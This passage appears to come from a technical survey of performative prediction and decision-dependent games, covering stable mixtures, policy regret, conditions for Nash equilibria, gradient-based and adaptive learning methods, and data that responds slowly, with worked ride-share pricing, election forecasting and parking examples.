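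It isn't a coarse correlated equilibrium either, which is a distribution over joint decisions where no player would gain by committing to one fixed decision while the others kept drawing from the distribution. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, recall that players with low regret approach such an equilibrium in ordinary games. That result doesn't apply here because it assumes that a player compares its losses with those it would really have had from another decision. Firm 1's records don't contain the loss it would have had after passengers responded to a different price.

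Even a coarse correlated equilibrium does not account for how competitors would react. If firm 2 retrained after firm 1's price cut, firm 2's mark-up would settle at 8.07 and firm 1's expected loss would be $-37.47$. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines policy regret, which includes such reactions by comparing a player's loss with the loss of a fixed policy under the responses that this policy would have caused.

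| Standard | What stays fixed when a player considers an alternative |
|---|---|
| Stable mixture | the player's data and its rivals' decisions |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | its rivals' decisions |
| No policy regret | nothing |

Arora and colleagues show that achieving low regret in the usual sense can conflict with achieving low policy regret. In their example, a player that repeats the same action earns $\tfrac12$ per round, and no other strategy earns more in the long run. Switching after two equal actions earns 1 in that round, but the player earns nothing in any round where its previous two actions differ. Any player with low regret earns almost nothing, while one that never switches has high regret because, with its earlier actions held fixed, switching in any round would have earned 1.

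They also prove that the conflict disappears when two players both use no-regret algorithms that react gradually to each other. This is somewhat reassuring about competitors, but not about passengers, whose response changes a firm's demand in the same round. Some recent work aims for more than low regret on past data. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) reports experiments in which players that accounted for each other's reactions reached more cooperative outcomes with higher payoffs in games such as Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best if both hunt the stag.

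### Stable mixtures can be far from optimal

In the threshold example, the mixture also happens to be nearly optimal, since no single forecast has a squared error below 0.25 after accounting for its effect on the outcome. A similar mixture is the worst possible in the example from *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, where the event's probability always differs from the forecast by 0.01.

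Stability hardly distinguishes between forecasts in that example. Whatever single forecast the learner deploys, switching to the best alternative on the resulting data lowers the squared error by only $0.01^2=0.0001$, so every forecast, even the worst, is stable to within 0.0001.

A system can also have several stable mixtures of very different quality. In the problem of Miller and colleagues, always choosing 0 is stable but gives the highest possible loss. Choosing $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability is also stable, and with $\gamma=0.75$ it has the lowest possible loss, $-0.25$. The data from this mixture average out to zero, so any fixed decision would have a loss of at least 0 on them. Follow-the-leader starting from 1 drifts slowly towards 0. The theorem guarantees only that the algorithm reaches some stable mixture, which may have a high loss.

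*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives a single-learner algorithm that has low regret relative to the performatively optimal decision and ends with a nearly optimal decision. The losses don't have to be convex, but the data must change smoothly with the decision. So far, researchers can guarantee stability, but not optimality, without assumptions about the distribution map.

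### Drawing a past decision at random

With several players, the mixture is a distribution over joint decisions. The players have to draw the same past round, since separate draws may not be stable. Suppose two platforms each predict a video's watch time, and each platform's viewers watch for exactly as long as the other platform predicts. In half the rounds both predict 1 hour, and in the other half both predict 3 hours. Their predictions are always right, so the mixture is stable. If each platform drew one of its past predictions independently, it would be wrong by 2 hours half the time, for a mean squared error of 2. A constant prediction of 2 hours would reduce this to 1, so each platform would want to switch.

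Farina and Perdomo point out that the correlation arises naturally from the players' shared history. This answer works while the algorithms keep running, because the theorem then describes the rounds that took place and nobody has to draw a round at random. But if the players want to stop learning and use the mixture from then on, they need a common random number to pick the round. Branches of one company could arrange this easily, while independent competitors would have to coordinate.

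People may also object to a random draw deciding how an institution treats them. If one past model labels a pupil high-risk and another doesn't, chance determines whether the pupil gets extra help. This can happen even when the models are almost identical, as in the threshold example, where forecasts of 0.5 and 0.501 lead to opposite outcomes.

Farina and Perdomo reply that randomness is unavoidable in general, because a single stable model may not exist. They also note that in the Wisconsin schools, each pupil's outcome depends on the prediction that pupil receives, but the education department judges its models by their average performance over all pupils. If the department can't improve that average on the data it has, it has no reason to retrain. A mixture therefore makes sense for the department, but a pupil could still object that the draw was unfair.

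### How few deployments are enough

With general convex losses, the no-regret method needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ deployments to reach stability within $\epsilon$, or about 10,000 for $\epsilon=0.01$. In September 2026, Farina and Perdomo published a method for a single learner for which the number of deployments grows only as $d\log(1/\epsilon)$.

1. Deploy a decision near the centre of the region still under consideration, collect a batch of data and compute the average gradient.
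2. Cut the region through the deployed decision and keep the side on which the gradient suggests that the loss falls.
3. Repeat until the region is very small. For every alternative, there is then at least one deployed decision that the alternative would barely improve on, judging by that decision's own data.
4. Calculate weights for the deployed decisions, without any further deployments, so that no alternative does much better than the whole mixture. The minimax theorem of game theory guarantees that such weights exist.

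In the threshold example, the method first deploys 0.5. The outcome is 1, so it keeps the upper half of the range. It then deploys 0.75, the outcome is 0, and it keeps the part between 0.5 and 0.75. The next deployments are 0.625, 0.5625 and so on. The seventh is about 0.508, and an equal mixture of 0.5 and 0.508 is stable to within 0.004. Follow-the-leader takes about 770 rounds to reach the same stability.

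The method builds on *Expected Variational Inequalities* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025), which showed that an equilibrium condition can be much easier to satisfy on average over a distribution than at a single point. Farina and Perdomo adapted that paper's algorithm to gradients estimated from samples. The table omits constants and all logarithmic factors except the $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

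| Method and loss | Deployments | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret, convex | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| No-regret, strongly convex | $1/\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon$ |
| Repeated cuts, convex | $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ | $d/\epsilon^2$ |
| Repeated cuts, strongly convex | $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ | $d/\epsilon$ |

The final mixture contains at most as many models as the method of repeated cuts deploys. For one company setting prices at 11 locations, repeated cuts need roughly 50 deployments for $\epsilon=0.01$. The no-regret method needs 10,000 under general convex losses but only about 100 under strongly convex losses, where the advantage of repeated cuts is therefore small. For a model with 1,000 parameters, repeated cuts need about 4,600 deployments, so the no-regret method is better if the loss is strongly convex. Repeated cuts are most useful for decisions with few parameters or when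 high accuracy matters.

A lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in general. When $\epsilon$ is at most of order $1/d$, some systems require a number of deployments of order

$$\min\left\{\frac1{\epsilon^2},\;d\log\frac1\epsilon\right\}.$$

The proof turns a convex minimisation problem into a performative one in which each deployment reveals only the value and slope of a function at one point. Any method that found a stable mixture in fewer deployments than the bound would also minimise the function with fewer queries than have been proved necessary. The bound covers only the number of deployments, and Farina and Perdomo don't know whether the amount of data used is also close to the minimum.

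They also show when a learner doesn't need randomness. If the loss is strongly convex and $\rho\le1$, the learner can replace the mixture with its mean, a single decision that is stable to within the same $\epsilon$. This requires a slightly stronger, gradient-based form of stability, which the new method provides if the batches are large enough. The result is the first finite-data guarantee for a single stable decision at exactly $\rho=1$, where plain retraining can cycle. When $\rho<1$, the number of deployments doesn't grow as $\rho$ approaches 1, although a nearly stable decision may then be far from the stable equilibrium. The mean doesn't help in the threshold example, because any single forecast makes the outcome jump away from it.

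The few-deployment results don't yet cover several players, a case Farina and Perdomo leave to future work. Their method requires control over every deployed decision, but each firm in a market controls only its own price. Independent firms that want a stable mixture therefore still need the larger number of deployments that no-regret learning takes.

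## Finding a Nash equilibrium

If both ride-share firms retrain, they settle at a mark-up of 8.33 dollars, and either firm could then lower its loss by cutting its price. To reach the Nash mark-up of 6.25 dollars, each firm has to follow its full gradient $P_i+Q_i$, which includes the effect of its own price on its demand. Firms usually don't know $Q_i$, and even if they knew it exactly, following the full gradient might not lead to an equilibrium.

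### When gradient steps lead to an equilibrium

Let $v(x)$ be the list of all the players' full gradients at the joint decision $x$. The game is strongly monotone with constant $\mu>0$ if

$$\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)^\top(x-x')\;\ge\;\mu\,\|x-x'\|^2\quad\text{for all }x,x'.$$

This inequality guarantees that two different joint decisions move closer together if the players take a small enough step against their gradients from each one. J. B. Rosen proved in 1965 that such a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium when every player's range of decisions is convex, closed and bounded.

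Narang and colleagues point out that strongly convex losses are not enough for this, although they are enough in a separable game with fixed data. One reason is that the movement of the data can make a player's own expected loss curve downwards, as happens in the one-learner example of Miller and colleagues when $\rho>\tfrac12$.

The players' effects on each other can also be too strong for the game to be monotone. In the running example, firm $i$'s full gradient is $v_i=1.8x_i-0.2x_j-10$. Suppose, unrealistically, that a rival's extra dollar brought a firm 2,000 rides a day instead of 200, so that $v_i=1.8x_i-2x_j-10$. Each firm's expected loss would still curve upwards in its own price. But raising both prices by a dollar would lower both gradients by 0.2, so gradient steps would move the higher pair of prices further from the lower pair. Prices would climb to the cap of 25 dollars, which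 is a Nash equilibrium of that market. Without monotonicity, players lose the guarantee but may still find an equilibrium.

### A sufficient condition

Narang and colleagues give a condition that implies strong monotonicity. It treats separately the two ways in which $x$ enters $Q_i$. Let

$$Q_i(x;y)=\frac{d}{du}\,\mathbb E_{z_i\sim\mathcal D_i(u,\,x_{-i})}\,\ell_i(y,z_i)\Big|_{u=x_i}$$

be the slope that comes from moving the data around $x$ while the decision inside the loss stays at $y$. The ordinary $Q_i$ is $Q_i(x;x)$. If $\rho<\tfrac12$, and if for every fixed $y$ the list of the $Q_i(x;y)$ satisfies the inequality above with $\mu=0$, then the game is strongly monotone with constant $(1-2\rho)\alpha$.

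The requirement on $Q_i(x;y)$ concerns an artificial game in which the players can only change the data. With one player, it requires the average loss of any fixed decision to be convex in the deployed decision.

The proof starts from the constant $\alpha$ of the gradients $P_i$ when the data stay fixed. Letting the data respond can reduce this constant by at most $\rho\alpha$, as in the contraction theorem for retraining. Adding $Q_i$ can reduce it by at most another $\rho\alpha$, because the decision inside the loss changes too. The requirement on $Q_i(x;y)$ ensures that the rest of the change in $Q_i$ does not reduce the constant further.

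The limit of one half can't be raised in general, because the example of Miller and colleagues meets every other requirement and its performative risk has a curvature of exactly $(1-2\rho)\alpha$.

Still, many games with a larger $\rho$ are monotone. In the running example, $Q_i(x;y)=0.4\,y_i$ doesn't depend on $x$ at all, so that requirement holds, but $\rho$ is 0.632 and the theorem doesn't apply. A direct calculation settles the matter. If two pairs of prices differ by $(\Delta_1,\Delta_2)$, the left-hand side of the inequality is

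$$1.8\,(\Delta_1^2+\Delta_2^2)-0.4\,\Delta_1\Delta_2\;\ge\;1.6\,(\Delta_1^2+\Delta_2^2),$$

so the game is strongly monotone with constant 1.6. The theorem allows for the worst case, in which the response of the data weakens the pull towards equilibrium twice. Here it strengthens the pull both times, because a high price drives away customers and so gives the firm a reason to lower it.

Suppose two firms have this loss, and each loses $a$ thousand rides for each dollar it adds to its own price and gains $b$ thousand for each dollar its rival adds. The constant is then $1+2a-b$. It is 2.4 in the overshooting market ($a=0.9$, $b=0.4$), where full retraining diverges. Even without the goodwill penalty, which gives the loss its curvature, the constant in the running example would be 0.6.

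The monotonicity test is also less sensitive to measurement error than the tests for retraining were. With standard errors of 0.1, the least favourable values inside the 95% intervals are about $a=0.2$ and $b=0.4$, and at those values the constant is still 1. An analyst needs estimates of both influences to calculate it.

Pricing may be an unusually friendly case. Narang and colleagues expect decision-dependent games in general not to be monotone.

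### Two election forecasters

In Narang and colleagues' election example, a forecast of a large margin can persuade people to stay at home, and voters look at more than one platform. Platform $i$ chooses weights $x_i$ for features $\theta$ such as past polling averages, and the outcome it tries to predict is

$$z_i=\varphi_i(\theta)+A_ix_i+A_{-i}x_{-i}+w_i,$$

where $\varphi_i(\theta)$ is the part that doesn't depend on forecasts and $w_i$ is noise. The loss is $\tfrac12\|z_i-\theta^\top x_i\|^2$. Unlike in the pricing game, $Q_i(x;y)$ now depends on $x$, because the effect of moving the margin depends on how wrong the forecast already is. With $n$ platforms, the requirement on $Q_i(x;y)$ holds if

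$$\sqrt{n-1}\;\max_i\|A_{-i}^\top A_i\|\;\le\;\min_i\lambda_{\min}(A_i^\top A_i).$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. The condition means that the rivals' effects on a platform's data must be small compared with the platform's own effect.

Suppose each platform publishes a single number. Raising its own forecast by one point moves the margin by $a$, and raising a rival's by one point moves it by $b$. The condition then becomes $(n-1)|b|\le|a|$. If the platforms are equally influential, two just meet the condition and three don't. This is strict for election forecasts, because all the platforms forecast the same election and a platform has no obvious reason to influence the margin more than its rivals do.

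The general conditions are stricter than this game requires. If three platforms each lower the margin by 0.1 per point, platform $i$'s full gradient is $1.21x_i+0.11\sum_{j\ne i}x_j$ plus a constant, so the game is strongly monotone with constant 1.1. When the response is linear and the loss is quadratic, calculating the constant directly seems better than relying on either general condition.

### Learning from losses alone

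Suppose the game is strongly monotone. What the players can do next depends on what they know, and the least demanding method uses only the losses they observe. In each round, every player draws a random direction $v_i$ of length 1, deploys $x_i+\delta v_i$ for a small $\delta$ and records the resulting loss, $\hat\ell_i$. It then steps against an estimate $g_i$ of its full gradient:

$$g_i=\frac{d_i\,\hat\ell_i}{\delta}\,v_i,\qquad x_i^{t+1}=\mathrm{proj}\big(x_i^t-\eta_t\,g_i\big),$$

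where $d_i$ is how many numbers player $i$ chooses. The projection is onto a slightly smaller range than the allowed one, so that the next perturbed decision is allowed too.

For a firm that sets one price, $v_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The average of $g_i$ over these two values is the loss at $x_i+\delta$ minus the loss at $x_i-\delta$, divided by $2\delta$, which is close to the slope of the loss at $x_i$.

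A numerical example shows the weakness. Suppose both firms charge 5 and $\delta=0.5$. If firm 1 tosses heads, it charges 5.50, has an expected loss of $-33.275$, and estimates its slope as $-66.55$. If it tosses tails, it charges 4.50, has an expected loss of $-31.275$, and estimates $+62.55$. The average of the two is $-2$, the correct slope, but both estimates are more than thirty times too large in magnitude, and the one from tails has the wrong sign. The firm would need to average estimates from about 1,000 rounds to reduce the standard error to the size of the slope. It could remove most of this noise by measuring its loss relative to a recent average, but random demand and the rival's experiments would still disturb the estimate.

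The method takes on the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$ rounds to bring the expected squared distance from the Nash equilibrium below $\epsilon$, where $d$ is the dimension of the joint decision. Narang and colleagues note that players can compute $P_i$ from their data and so need the random search only for $Q_i$. They expect this to improve the constants slightly without changing the rate.

### Knowing one's own influence

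If the data shift linearly with the decisions and player $i$ knows its influence matrix $A_i$, a single data point gives an unbiased estimate of the full gradient. In stochastic gradient play, each player draws one data point under the current joint decision and steps against the estimate

$$g_i=\nabla_i\ell_i+A_i^\top\,\nabla_{z_i}\ell_i,\qquad x_i^{t+1}=\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal X_i}\big(x_i^t-\eta_t\,g_i\big),$$

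where both slopes of the loss are taken at that decision and data point. For a ride-share firm this means

$$x_i^{t+1}=x_i^t+\eta_t\,(z_i^t-1.4\,x_i^t).$$

This method differs from the repeated stochastic gradient method only in using 1.4 in place of 1. The firm doesn't need to know how its rival's price affects it, since the demand it records already includes that effect. With $\eta=0.5$ and no noise, the mark-ups go from $(10,0)$ to $(6,6)$, then $(6.20,6.20)$, then $(6.24,6.24)$.

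With the same step-decay schedule as before, the number of rounds is of order

$$\frac{L^2}{\mu^2}\log\frac{2R}{\epsilon}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2\epsilon},$$

where $L$ now bounds how fast the full gradients change with the decisions. For small $\epsilon$ this is of order $1/\epsilon$, as in ordinary learning from fixed data. The penalty factor $1/(1-\rho)^2$ from retraining is absent because $\mu$ already includes the response of the data.

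The weak point is the estimate of $A_i$. If both firms believe that charging an extra dollar loses them $a$ thousand rides a day, they settle at a mark-up of $10/(1.2+a)$. Underestimating $a$ by 0.1 raises the mark-up from 6.25 to 6.67, and overestimating it by 0.1 lowers the mark-up to 5.88. If each firm estimates $A_i$ from 400 days of 50-cent experiments, a 95% interval for firm 1's final mark-up runs from about 5.6 to 6.9.

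One firm's mistake also affects the other firm. If firm 1 believes $a=0.2$ while firm 2 knows the correct value, 0.4, the mark-ups settle at 7.04 and 6.34. Compared with the Nash equilibrium, firm 1's expected loss is 0.44 higher and firm 2's is 1.0 lower.

### Learning the influence along the way

Narang and colleagues' adaptive gradient method drops the assumption that players know $A_i$. Each player keeps an estimate $\hat A_i$ of how the whole joint decision moves its data, with some columns for its own decision and some for its rivals'. In every round:

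1. The players deploy $x^t$, and player $i$ draws a data point $z_i^t$.
2. They deploy $x^t+u^t$, where $u^t$ is a random perturbation with mean zero, and player $i$ draws a second data point $q_i^t$.
3. Player $i$ takes the gradient step above, with its own columns of $\hat A_i^t$ in place of $A_i$.
4. Player $i$ corrects its estimate by online least squares:

$$\hat A_i^{t+1}=\hat A_i^t+\nu_t\,\big(q_i^t-z_i^t-\hat A_i^tu^t\big)(u^t)^\top .$$

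The base demand cancels out of $q_i^t-z_i^t$, so on average the difference equals the true influence times $u^t$. The correction compares the observed difference with the predicted one, $\hat A_i^tu^t$, and moves the estimate $\hat A_i^t$ a fraction of the way toward making them match.

Here is one round for firm 1, without random noise. Both firms charge 5, firm 1's estimates for its own price and its rival's are $(0,0)$, and the step sizes are $\eta=0.1$ and $\nu=0.25$.

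- Demand is 9. With an estimated influence of zero, the gradient is $5-9=-4$, so the next mark-up is 5.40.
- The perturbations are $+1$ for firm 1 and $-1$ for firm 2, so the firms charge 6 and 4, and firm 1's demand is 8.4.
- Demand has changed by $-0.6$, and the predicted change was 0. The new estimates are $0.25\times(-0.6)\times(1,-1)=(-0.15,\,0.15)$.

Firm 2's calculation is the same with the roles reversed, so it also moves to 5.40. In the next round the gradient is $5.40-8.92+0.15\times5.40=-2.71$, and the mark-up rises to 5.67. If both perturbations are now $+1$, demand falls by $0.2$, whereas firm 1 predicted no change, and its estimates become $(-0.20,\,0.10)$, half the true values of $(-0.4,\,0.2)$.

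Real demand is much noisier than this. If daily demand has a standard deviation of 1,000 rides, the difference between two days has a standard deviation of about 1,400, while the signal in the first round is 600. The method therefore shrinks both step sizes in proportion to $1/t$ to average out the noise over many rounds. The squared error of $\hat A_i$ falls as $1/t$, and the squared distance from the Nash equilibrium falls as $d/t$.

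The last column of the table ignores constants and takes two platforms with 11 prices each and $\epsilon=0.01$.

| Method | What a player must know | Order of rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative-free | its own losses | $d^2/\epsilon^2$ | 4.8 million |
| Stochastic gradient play | a linear response and its own $A_i$ | $1/\epsilon$ | 100 |
| Adaptive gradient | a linear response | $d/\epsilon$ | 2,200 |

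Narang and colleagues tried all three methods on simulated election forecasters, with 20 random starting points and influence matrices chosen to satisfy the election condition. The adaptive method converged at about the same rate as gradient play, though it lagged somewhat while still learning the matrices. This confirms the theory where its assumptions hold, but the simulation couldn't test those assumptions.

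### How much coordination the perturbations need

As written, the adaptive method requires competitors to deploy $x^t$ and $x^t+u^t$ at the same times. Each also has to know the others' perturbations to calculate $\hat A_i^tu^t$, and independent firms have little reason to share this information.

Most of it is unnecessary. A firm's gradient step uses only its own columns, which it can fit using only its own perturbation. Firm 1's demand changes by $-0.4u_1+0.2u_2$ plus noise. If $u_2$ is independent of $u_1$, firm 1 can treat the $0.2u_2$ term as more noise. With perturbations of one dollar, firm 2's experiments raise the variance of this noise from 2 to 2.04. Firm 2 could even change its price for another reason between the two samples, as long as the change is independent of $u_1$.

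The firms need independent perturbations. Suppose the same pricing software runs both firms and gives them identical perturbations. Demand then changes by $-0.2$ for each dollar that both prices rise, and no amount of data can separate the effects of the two prices. A joint fit that starts from zero converges to $-0.1$ for each, and both firms end up charging 7.69. Each firm should therefore draw its perturbations from private random numbers and, as in any pricing experiment, take its second sample before the rival can copy the change.

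### Responses that aren't linear

The methods that use $A_i$ also assume a linear response. Zhu, Fang and Yang show where the adaptive method depends on this assumption in *Online Performative Gradient Descent for Learning Nash Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games*. If the data follow $z_i=f_i(x)+\text{noise}$ for a nonlinear function $f_i$, the average of $q_i^t-z_i^t$ is $f_i(x^t+u^t)-f_i(x^t)$, which depends on the current decision $x^t$. Measurements from different rounds then estimate different quantities, and the convergence proof no longer holds.

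In practice the damage may be limited. A player needs only the slope of $f_i$ at its current decision, which it can estimate roughly with small symmetric perturbations. If decisions settle down, old measurements gradually have less influence on the estimate. Narang and colleagues also describe the linear model as a local approximation. But small perturbations make the noise relatively larger, and no theorem covers this case.

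Zhu and colleagues instead learn the whole response. In each round of their method, the players do two things:

1. They deploy a joint decision drawn at random from a fixed exploration distribution, record the data and update an estimate of $f_i$.
2. They return to $x^t$, draw a data point there and take a gradient step with the slope of the estimated $f_i$.

For linear responses the squared distance from the Nash equilibrium falls as $1/t$. For curved ones, the method fits a flexible smooth function with a kernel, a formula that says how similar two joint decisions are. The squared distance then falls as

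$$t^{-\frac{b-a}{b-a+2}},$$

where $b$, at most 2, measures how smooth the response is relative to the kernel, and $a$, at most 1 and less than $b$, depends on the kernel. With $b=2$ and $a=1$ the rate is $t^{-1/3}$, so halving the typical distance takes 64 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times in the linear case.

This was the first method with a guarantee for nonlinear responses in such games, though it still requires strong monotonicity. The experiments provide only weak support. Zhu and colleagues simulated two games in which two players each chose one number, and the errors fell at about the predicted rates over 10,000 rounds. But in both games each player's full gradient depends only on its own decision, so neither player's best decision depends on what the other does.

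Exploration also increases the firms' losses. If the two ride-share firms drew their exploratory mark-ups uniformly between 0 and 25 dollars, each would have an expected loss of $+31.25$ on those days, compared with $-35.16$ at the Nash equilibrium. One-dollar perturbations around the equilibrium would raise the expected loss by only 0.9.

Exploring a wide range can even make the answer worse if the model is too simple. In the market where each firm loses 1,200 rides per dollar above 8 dollars and 400 below, a straight line fitted to mark-ups drawn uniformly between 0 and 14 has a slope of about $-0.72$. Firms that used this slope would settle at a mark-up of 5.22, although the Nash mark-up is still 6.25. Exploring only below 8 dollars would give the right slope.

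### Acting on a wrong model

How much does such an error cost in general? Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, answer this for one learner. The learner deploys random decisions, fits a model of the distribution map to the results, and then calculates the best decision as if the model were correct. Let $M$ be the largest gap, over all decisions, between the true performative risk and the risk according to the model fitted on unlimited data. Let $S_n$ be the largest gap that comes from having only $n$ samples. The risk of the chosen decision is then at most

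$$2\,(M+S_n)$$

above the lowest achievable. More data shrink $S_n$ at a rate of about $1/\sqrt n$ but don't change $M$.

A coin whose response to the forecast is curved illustrates this. Suppose it lands heads with probability $0.5+0.1x+0.25x^2$ when the learner publishes a forecast $x$ between 0 and 1, and the learner fits the straight line $0.5+cx$. With unlimited data from uniformly random forecasts, the learner gets $c = 0.2875$.

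| Method | Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.69 | 0.215 |
| Wrong model with unlimited data | 0.84 | 0.189 |
| Best possible | 1 | 0.150 |

The wrong model recovers about 40% of the performance lost by retraining, and more data wouldn't increase that share. The bound is loose here, allowing an excess of up to 0.125 when the actual excess is 0.039.

It also covers populations in which some people behave unpredictably. If the model is right about 95% of people and the other 5% act arbitrarily, the resulting excess risk is at most 20% of the largest possible loss.

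Methods that assume no model are an alternative, but they learn slowly. Jagadeesan and colleagues' method has an excess risk of order $n^{-1/(d+1)}$. With five parameters, halving this risk takes 64 times as much data, compared with 4 times for $S_n$. Lin and Zrnic's simulations followed this pattern. The excess risk quickly approached zero with a correct model and levelled off above zero with a wrong one. A derivative-free method improved slowly, while retraining soon stopped at a poor solution.

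Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, extend the approach to Nash equilibria among several players. Each player's response model is estimated from a small set of complete records, and machine-generated predictions for a larger, incomplete set make the estimates more precise. The players then compute the equilibrium implied by the fitted models. The paper proves a central limit theorem for this estimated equilibrium, which gives confidence intervals. It also shows that, under suitable conditions, no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

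Those intervals describe the equilibrium of the best-fitting model, which isn't the true Nash equilibrium if the model is wrong. In the coin example, they would narrow around 0.84 instead of 1. A narrow interval therefore gives no information about $M$, and an analyst should also check the model's forecasts against data from decisions that weren't used to fit it.

Zhong and colleagues argue that players should aim for a stable equilibrium instead, because demand can take many forms, such as an S-shaped curve, and a Nash equilibrium computed from the wrong form is unreliable. This is a good reason to distrust precise answers, but not to ignore influence altogether. A ride-share firm that retrains is in effect assuming that its influence is zero. If both firms instead assumed any value between 0 and $-1.2$ (three times the true value), they would end up closer to the Nash price than by retraining.

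### Games that aren't monotone

All the guarantees in this section for algorithms that seek a Nash equilibrium among several players assume strong monotonicity. Narang and colleagues review results under weaker conditions, which come mostly from general game theory. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour showed that when the inequality holds only with $\mu=0$, players still converge eventually if they add a penalty to their losses and gradually reduce it to zero. If the inequality fails even with $\mu=0$, gradient steps can converge to a Nash equilibrium from nearby starting points, but there may be several equilibria, and some may be only local, meaning that no player can gain from a small change in its decision but one might gain from a larger change.

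Small gradient steps can't cycle in a game with a potential function, which is a single function whose slope in each player's decision equals the slope of that player's own loss. The players behave as if they were jointly minimising this function. The running example has a potential function because each firm's price affects the other's demand equally. It is $0.9x_1^2+0.9x_2^2-0.2x_1x_2-10x_1-10x_2$. If the two cross-effects differed, the game would have no potential function, though it could still be monotone.

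Recent work has done little to fill the gap. Mahrous and Di Pietro's threshold concerns stable equilibria rather than Nash equilibria, as do the 2026 results they cite as related work, on computational hardness and on mixtures that need no smoothness. In a game that isn't monotone, players can still run these algorithms from several starting points and test the joint decisions they reach. Each player in turn tries other decisions while the rest hold theirs fixed, and if any player finds an improvement, the joint decision isn't a Nash equilibrium. With noisy data and many possible decisions, it is much easier to refute an equilibrium this way than to confirm one.

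## When the data responds slowly or players update at different speeds

Except for the no-regret guarantee, the results so far assume that the data depend only on the current joint decision. But passengers may take weeks to notice a new price, and competitors rarely change their prices on the same day. Slow responses do little harm to retraining but can badly distort estimates of influence.

### Data with memory

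Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let each round's distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the current decision. In one version, geometric decay, the data move a fixed fraction $\delta$ of the way to a resting distribution each round:

$$\mathcal D_t=(1-\delta)\,\mathcal D_{t-1}+\delta\,\mathcal D(x^t).$$

Here $\mathcal D(x)$ is the distribution the data would eventually reach if the learner kept deploying $x$. The memoryless model is the case $\delta=1$.

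Suppose $\delta=0.5$ in the running example. Both firms charge 5 dollars and demand has settled at 9. Firm 1 then raises its mark-up to 6 and keeps it there, which gives a resting demand of 8.6. The last column shows where both firms would settle if they aimed for the Nash equilibrium using the influence in the third column.

| Rounds at the new price | Firm 1's mean demand | Apparent influence per dollar | Resulting mark-up |
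|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.80 | −0.20 | 7.14 |
| 2 | 8.70 | −0.30 | 6.67 |
| 3 | 8.65 | −0.35 | 6.45 |
| Settled | 8.60 | −0.40 | 6.25 |

After one round, half of the response is still to come. A firm that treats the change so far as the full response concludes that raising its price by a dollar loses it 200 rides a day instead of 400, so it sets its price too high. If it knew $\delta$, it could correct its estimate of $-0.20$ by dividing it by 0.5.

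### Retraining without waiting

Retraining is more forgiving. Suppose two runs have data that differ by a distance $W$. The retrained decisions then differ by at most $\beta W/\alpha$, and their resting distributions by at most $\rho W$. The next round's data therefore differ by at most

$$(1-\delta)W+\delta\rho W.$$

This is smaller than $W$ whenever $\rho<1$, so under geometric decay slow responses delay convergence but don't prevent it.

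Slow responses can even help. In the pricing game, retraining every round with $\delta=0.5$ is equivalent to moving halfway to the retrained price in the memoryless game, which stabilises the overshooting market. The gap between the two prices would shrink to 0.15 times its size each round. If an app began notifying passengers of every price change, the same market would start to oscillate.

Other kinds of memory let feedback build up. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the next outcome is 1 plus 0.6 times the previous outcome plus 0.6 times the forecast. Raising the forecast by one unit raises the outcome by 0.6 in the first round, but by 1.5 in the long run. A one-round measurement would give an estimate of 0.6 for $\rho$, yet retraining diverges, with each change 1.2 times the last.

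Their general theorem allows for this. Let $\varepsilon$ bound how far the next distribution moves per unit change in either the previous distribution or the decision. Retraining converges if

$$\varepsilon\Big(1+\frac\beta\alpha\Big)<1.$$

This is the earlier condition $\rho<1$ with sensitivity $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which bounds how far the resting distribution can move when decisions change. The condition is too strict for geometric decay with small $\delta$, because the single constant $\varepsilon$ has to bound both how much the data depends on its past and how much it responds to decisions.

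Waiting for the data to settle before each retraining also leads to a stable point, but usually takes longer. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants who reacted to the current classifier, the previous one and the one before that. Retraining every round reached stability sooner, while retraining every three rounds needed fewer retrainings when applicants responded weakly or moderately. Under a moderate response, delaying retraining only slightly reduced the disadvantage of reacting to an older classifier. Over the first ten rounds, the group reacting to the current classifier received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the group reacting to the oldest one under immediate retraining, and 2.09% more under delayed retraining.

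### What waiting costs

A learner that wants the optimal decision, not just a stable one, has more reason to wait for the data to respond. In *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022), the learner holds each decision for $n$ rounds and then takes one gradient step. The bias from the unfinished response shrinks as $(1-\delta)^n$, so $n$ needs to grow only logarithmically with the desired accuracy. If the learner knows its influence matrix, reaching accuracy $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\tfrac1\epsilon\log\tfrac1\epsilon$ rounds in total, compared with $\tfrac1\epsilon$ when the data has no memory.

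Even with that logarithm, the wait can be long. Ray and colleagues used data from SFpark, a San Francisco programme that adjusted parking prices about every eight weeks to keep 60–80% of spaces occupied. For one block, they estimated that 4.1% of the remaining response happened each week. At that rate, only 28% of the response has happened after eight weeks, and reaching 90% takes 55 weeks.

They then simulated 120 weeks of pricing on that block. Their methods reached the 70% occupancy target at lower prices than the city had charged. When the influence matrix was known, waiting longer between price changes brought the price closer to the optimum. A method that used only observed losses did better with more frequent changes because it needed many more updates. The simulation assumes that occupancy responds to price along the straight line that Ray and colleagues fitted to data from the start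 and end of the programme. On another block, the fitted line implied that higher prices attract more cars, which probably reflects a change in demand over those years rather than the effect of price.

The target here is the decision with the lowest loss if the learner keeps it forever. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the problem is a Markov decision process, in which the current distribution is the state and the deployed model is the action. A planner could then vary its decisions over time, for example by raising a price briefly and cutting it before most passengers notice.

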